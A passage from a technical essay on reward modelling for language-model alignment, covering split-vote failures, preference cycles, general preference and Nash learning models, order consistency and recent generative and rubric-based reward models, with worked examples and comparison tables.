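Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea and 40% prefer another. Raters pick the best of three responses, two of which paraphrase the majority's idea while the third expresses the minority's. The majority splits evenly between its two responses, so the three get 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices. The softmax rule gives the minority response the highest score, by ln(40/30), or 0.29. If raters had compared one response for each idea, the majority response would have led by ln(60/40), or 0.41.

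Xu and colleagues derived a general condition for this failure when the starting model generates the responses. The condition depends on the average share of responses that express the popular idea, counting only sets that contain both ideas. If the popular idea's support among raters is below that share, training favors the other idea. With pairs, the share is always one half, so training favors the majority's idea. With sets of four and a starting model that expresses the popular idea 80% of the time, the share is 66%, so training favors the other idea even when 60% of raters support the popular one. The failure is more likely when the starting model already leans toward what people want.

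They reproduced the effect with a real reward model and the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 generated short answers and GPT-4 generated more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, who preferred an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. A reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of choices correctly on new pairs. When each training choice was instead between one short answer and three informative ones, accuracy on the same test fell below 50%, worse than guessing. The raters still chose an informative answer about 70% of the time, but they chose each of the three only about 23% of the time, compared with 30% for the short one.

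Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the flaw is mild in standard RLHF, which compares responses in pairs. Ziegler and colleagues used choices among four texts, so their data was exposed to it. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings but broke them into pairs, which avoids the split vote. Near-duplicates can still distort a model fitted to pairs by changing the Borda count.

Comparing responses in pairs does not prevent this problem if the training method uses the policy's own probabilities as scores. Suppose the popular idea has 10 phrasings and the other has 100. To match the raters' 60–40 split on every pair, each phrasing of the popular idea must be 1.5 times as probable as each phrasing of the other. The popular idea then has a total weight of 15 against 100, so the policy expresses it 13% of the time. Ideas that take more words usually have more phrasings, so Xu and colleagues expect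 this kind of training to favor long answers.

### Cycles

If a reward model scores A above B and B above C, it must score A above C. No set of scores can therefore match a cycle in which people usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which each of these preferences holds two thirds of the time. To fit any one of them, the Bradley–Terry model needs a reward gap of ln 2, or 0.69. The three gaps would have to add up to 2.08, but

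(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

whatever the rewards are. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a coin toss for every pair, although the raters have clear preferences on all of them.

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, known since the 18th century.

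It is harder to tell how often raters' preferences are cyclic, because random error also produces cycles in their labels. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair among three responses would produce a cycle 25% of the time, and raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model produce some too. Only repeated labels on the same three pairs can show that the underlying preferences are cyclic.

Human preference datasets rarely have such labels, and some exclude cycles by construction. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers. Most come from online forums, where the preferred answer in each pair is the one with the higher vote score, so these preferences cannot form a cycle. The rankings that trained InstructGPT could not contain one either.

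Theory gives a rough idea of how often disagreement alone could produce majority cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) considers raters for whom every ranking of the responses is equally likely. With three responses and at least five raters, the chance of a cycle stays above a fixed constant no matter how many raters are added. For a very large group, that chance is about 9% with three responses, and with 30 responses the chance that some three of them form a cycle is at least 60%. But these raters have no tastes in common. Actual raters agree with one another about 73% of the time, so cycles among them should be rarer.

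*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a comparison of 20 language models. More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of the cycles came from position bias, a tendency to choose whichever response appears first or second. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant.

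Cycles also affect the rankings that language models produce when they judge chatbots. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that when a judge compares each chatbot only with a fixed baseline, the ranking depends on the choice of baseline. The paper proposes comparing every chatbot with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results, which brought the rankings closer to human ones. The Bradley–Terry model is a useful summary of the tournament even though the judge's choices do not follow it exactly.

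A judge's cycles may also come from combining several consistent orderings, as Condorcet's do. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a language model can have several such orderings and use different ones on different occasions. A mixture model can recover them from the pooled choices. If human cycles arise in the same way, fitting separate rewards to different groups of raters would explain more than a model that only permits cycles.

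### Vectors in place of scores

One way to model cyclic preferences is to train a network that takes both responses as input and predicts which one raters will prefer. It can learn any pattern of preferences, but its prediction may change when the responses are swapped, and comparing every pair among 64 responses requires running it 2,016 times. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a general preference model that needs only 64 runs, because it processes each response once and gives it a vector instead of a score.

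In the simplest version, each vector has two coordinates. If A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the expression in brackets, so the two probabilities add to 1. If the second coordinate is 1 for every response, the expression becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the score difference in the Bradley–Terry model.

Cycles become possible when the vectors point in different directions. Let A be (1, 0), B be (−0.5, 0.87) and C be (−0.5, −0.87), three arrows of equal length spaced evenly around a circle. The expression equals 0.87 for A against B, B against C and C against A, so the first in each pair wins 70% of the time. The full model adds up several such terms, each with its own pair of coordinates and a weight that depends on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues proved that with enough coordinates, the model can reproduce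 any table of pairwise preferences.

The table compares the two kinds of model. The last three rows describe policies after three rounds of training against 8-billion-parameter versions of each.

| Measure | Bradley–Terry | General preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on four datasets built to contain cycles | 50.0–62.9% | 100% |
| RewardBench accuracy, 2 billion parameters | 74.9% | 82.3% |
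| RewardBench accuracy, 8 billion parameters | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 38.6% | 41.5% |
| Win rate adjusted for length | 40.4% | 39.0% |
| Average response length | 1,969 tokens | 3,249 tokens |

The first row confirms the mathematics, since a single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, but it does not show that natural data contain cycles. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the gain shrinks from 7.4 points to 1.3 with the larger network. Zhang and colleagues also used the same benchmark to pick the best vector size, though even the two-coordinate version beat Bradley–Terry.

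The benefit to trained policies is doubtful. Across 12 comparisons with different model sizes, training methods and rounds, the general preference model always gave a higher raw win rate, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. After adjustment for length, it did worse in 10 of the 12. Much of the raw gain seems to come from longer answers, and a model that can express more complicated preferences can still learn a preference for length.

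Later work builds on the same idea. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates preferences into a part that a single score can express and a cyclic remainder. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the general preference model to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. It calculates how much better each response is than the others on each dimension, then combines the results.

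### A policy that no other policy beats

A model of cyclic preferences raises the question of what the policy should do, since a cycle has no best response. Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. In symbols, it chooses π to maximize

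min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

where P averages over the responses that the two policies generate. This is the equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the raters decide who wins.

In Dong and colleagues' cycle, a policy that always produces A loses two thirds of the time to one that always produces C. The equilibrium is to produce each response a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. No policy can win more than half its comparisons against this mix.

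Munos and colleagues use a similar example to show how abruptly the best policy under RLHF can change when the mix of raters changes. One type of rater prefers B to A, another prefers A to C and a third prefers C to B, and each is indifferent about the other pairs. If the three types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the Bradley–Terry model gives A the highest score, and without a KL penalty the best policy always produces A. If the shares change to 36%, 32% and 32%, the best policy always produces B. The Nash policy produces A, B and C 35%, 35% and 30% of the time in the first case and 32%, 32% and 36% in the second. Munos and colleagues consider this a better reflection of diverse preferences. However, each user gets a random draw regardless of type, so the Nash policy does not match responses to people.

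Finding the equilibrium takes some care. A policy that trains against its latest version can go around in circles, moving from A to C to B and back to A. Averaging all the past versions would solve this, but storing many copies of a large language model is expensive. In Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting model:

1. Form the blend by multiplying powers of the two policies' probabilities, with most of the weight on the current policy.
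2. Generate one response from the current policy and one from the blend.
3. Ask the preference model how likely a rater is to prefer the policy's response.
4. Make that response more likely if the probability is above one half and less likely if it is below, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

They proved that an idealized version of this procedure converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game without storing past policies, and that its distance from the equilibrium shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

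In a summarization experiment judged by another language model, the best Nash-MD policy beat an RLHF policy in 59.8% of comparisons. The result depended heavily on the blend of current policy and starting model that Nash-MD trained against. The win rate was 28.4% when the starting model had three quarters of the weight, and 48.9% when the policy trained against its current version alone. Munos and colleagues caution that the two approaches relied on different learned models and that they had not tuned the settings, so the experiment shows that Nash-MD works on language models but doesn't establish that it is better than RLHF.

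### The case for getting only the order right

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, defend simple scores on different grounds. A public leaderboard of 130 chatbots had used more than 1.7 million comparisons, enough to estimate a Bradley–Terry score for each chatbot directly. Preference datasets are far too sparse for that, so a reward model has to predict scores from the features of each response.

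They then argue that a reward model does not need to predict choice probabilities at all. Suppose a developer generates many responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Squaring positive rewards, taking their logarithms or applying any other increasing function leaves the same response on top. The learned reward r̂ only has to satisfy

(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)) × (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) > 0

for every pair with different true rewards, a condition they call order consistency. On raters, they assume only that the chance of a correct choice rises from one half as the true gap grows. The logistic curve is one possibility among many. If raters pick the better response more often than not, a model that predicts the more common choice for each pair will have the right order.

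Their formal guarantee is stricter, requiring the reward model to agree with more than 85% of the labels. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models agreed with only about 72%. When raters are noisy, even a perfect ordering would disagree with many labels, so the guarantee does not apply to most of the data from earlier sections.

Sun and colleagues propose an ordinary classifier as an alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss. The classifier predicts whether the rater chose a response, taking each response separately, and the prediction serves as the response's score. Any standard classification method can be used, including decision trees. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, across six language models, two datasets, three ways of sampling responses and six levels of label noise, among other variations, and report that the classifiers performed well.

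If each response faces randomly chosen opponents, the classifier estimates the response's average win rate, which is again the Borda count. The estimate can mislead if some responses face stronger opponents than others. A response with a reward of 2 that only faced one with a reward of 3 would win 27% of the time, while a response with a reward of 0 that only faced one with a reward of −2 would win 88%. A classifier based on these records would score the worse response higher. The Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, accounts for the strength of opponents, provided other comparisons connect the two pairs.

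### Why the size of the gaps matters

Picking the best of several responses requires only the order of their rewards, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between them. With a KL penalty of weight λ, the optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/λ), where r is its reward, as the derivation of direct preference optimization showed. At λ = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds between two responses by 2.7, and a gap of 1 multiplies them by 22,000. Changing the rewards without changing their order can therefore turn a slight preference for one response into near certainty.

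The gaps between rewards also matter when one change in the policy affects many prompts. Suppose a terser style would raise the reward of answers to coding questions from 2 to 4 and lower the reward of answers to medical questions from 1 to 0. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the average rises from 1.5 to 2, so training favors the change. If the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 4 were instead 0, 3, 3.5 and 4, their order would be the same, but the terser style would lower the average from 3.25 to 2.

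Rescaling the rewards does not remove the problem. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, generates several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 10, the middle one is below average and becomes less likely, but if the rewards are 0, 9 and 10, it is above average and becomes more likely.

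The Bradley–Terry loss produces gaps between scores, but their size is meaningful only if the human model is roughly right. The largest gaps are also the hardest to estimate, so Sun and colleagues suggest comparing responses of similar quality. Their defense therefore holds when a developer uses the reward model to select responses, but it is much weaker when the developer trains a policy on the scores.

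### More detail, more disagreement

Dong and colleagues asked whether building a reward model on a better language model would help. A reward model first turns each response into a list of features, then computes a score from them. They showed that the reward model's expected loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor of the raters' choices by the sum of two parts. The embedding loss comes from responses that have the same features although raters treat them differently. The agreement cost comes from preferences that the features capture but no set of scores can match.

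In their example, A, B and C have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and form the cycle described above. A model that uses only the first feature cannot distinguish A from C, so it has to predict an even split between them, although two thirds of raters prefer C. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three responses, but the preferences it has to fit then form the full cycle. The agreement cost also arises without a cycle, whenever the odds violate Luce's product rule.

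They measured both parts on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot conversations. As the features became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. This is evidence that pooled human preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model, even when each person's own ranking is consistent.

Dong and colleagues also argue that too much detail can make the reward model worse overall, since the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Cycles alone cannot explain this, because a model with more detailed features can always give the same scores as a less detailed one, so its best possible loss is never higher. An intermediate optimum must come from imperfect fitting or from limits on which scores are allowed. The decomposition does show that better features eventually stop helping, because the remaining loss comes from disagreements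 that a single score cannot represent.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

The Bradley–Terry loss is still widely used. In *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2026), Feng, He and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University call Bradley–Terry the most common statistical model of preferences. Its main competitor is the generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment before giving a verdict.

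DeepSeek tested a generative reward model and a Bradley–Terry model, each with 27 billion parameters, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reproduces the results. The generative model averaged 69.9 across four benchmarks and the Bradley–Terry model 68.6, but each scored higher on two of the four. The Bradley–Terry model led 68.3 to 64.7 on a test of human preferences and 66.7 to 59.8 on a test of correctness. The generative model led 69.0 to 57.9 on RMB and 86.9 to 81.7 on RewardBench. Without RewardBench, whose questions may have leaked into training data, the averages were almost identical.

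Developers often train a generative judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the rater's choice and 0 otherwise. Feng and colleagues found this training unstable and often worse than the plain Bradley–Terry loss. One reason they give is that it weights every comparison equally, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss gives more weight to those the model gets wrong.

Their own method restores the likelihood. The judge writes its thoughts about one response at a time and then answers whether the response is good. The probability of "yes" serves as the response's strength p, and

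P(A preferred to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

which is the form that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The judge's thoughts vary from one attempt to the next, so each p is an average over many possible trains of thought, which training estimates from a sample. The method consistently outperformed the earlier ways of training such judges on comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, instruction following and mathematics.

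*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* instead has the model predict a probability for each of several ratings. The chance that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. If the ratings followed Gumbel distributions of a fixed shape, this would be the Bradley–Terry model. Without that restriction, a response's ratings can have two peaks, one for raters who love it and one for raters who hate it. The model can also represent weak cycles. If A is equally likely to get 2, 4 or 9, B to get 1, 6 or 8, and C to get 3, 5 or 7, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. All three average 5, however, so the cycle has no effect on a policy trained on the average rating.

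Written rubrics break quality into separate criteria, but the scores on those criteria still have to be combined. Jahan and colleagues scored answers on nine criteria, such as completeness, factuality and the use of examples, and fitted a logistic regression to the differences in scores between the two answers in each pair. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the criteria as features. It predicted human preferences about as well as leading language models did. Coherence and completeness had the largest weights, while factuality had only a moderate one, so weights fitted to raters' choices also reflect what raters tend to overlook.

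For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check of the answer. Feng and colleagues credit such checks with much of the recent progress in reasoning, and note that extending them to tasks without checkable answers remains largely unexplored. The table lists what each method still assumes about raters.

| Source of the reward | Assumptions about raters |
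|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model | One shared standard, equal reliability, errors that fade as the gap grows, and no cycles |
| Judge that scores each response separately (Feng and colleagues) | The same, because the likelihood is the same |
| Judge that compares two responses and trains to match raters | One shared standard and labels that are right more often than wrong; cycles are allowed |
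| Judge with no training on raters' labels | None about raters, but the judge's own position bias and cycles enter the reward |
| Rubric with fitted weights (Jahan and colleagues) | The same as Bradley–Terry, and that the listed criteria cover what raters care about |
| Automatic check | None about raters, but whoever writes the check decides what counts as correct |
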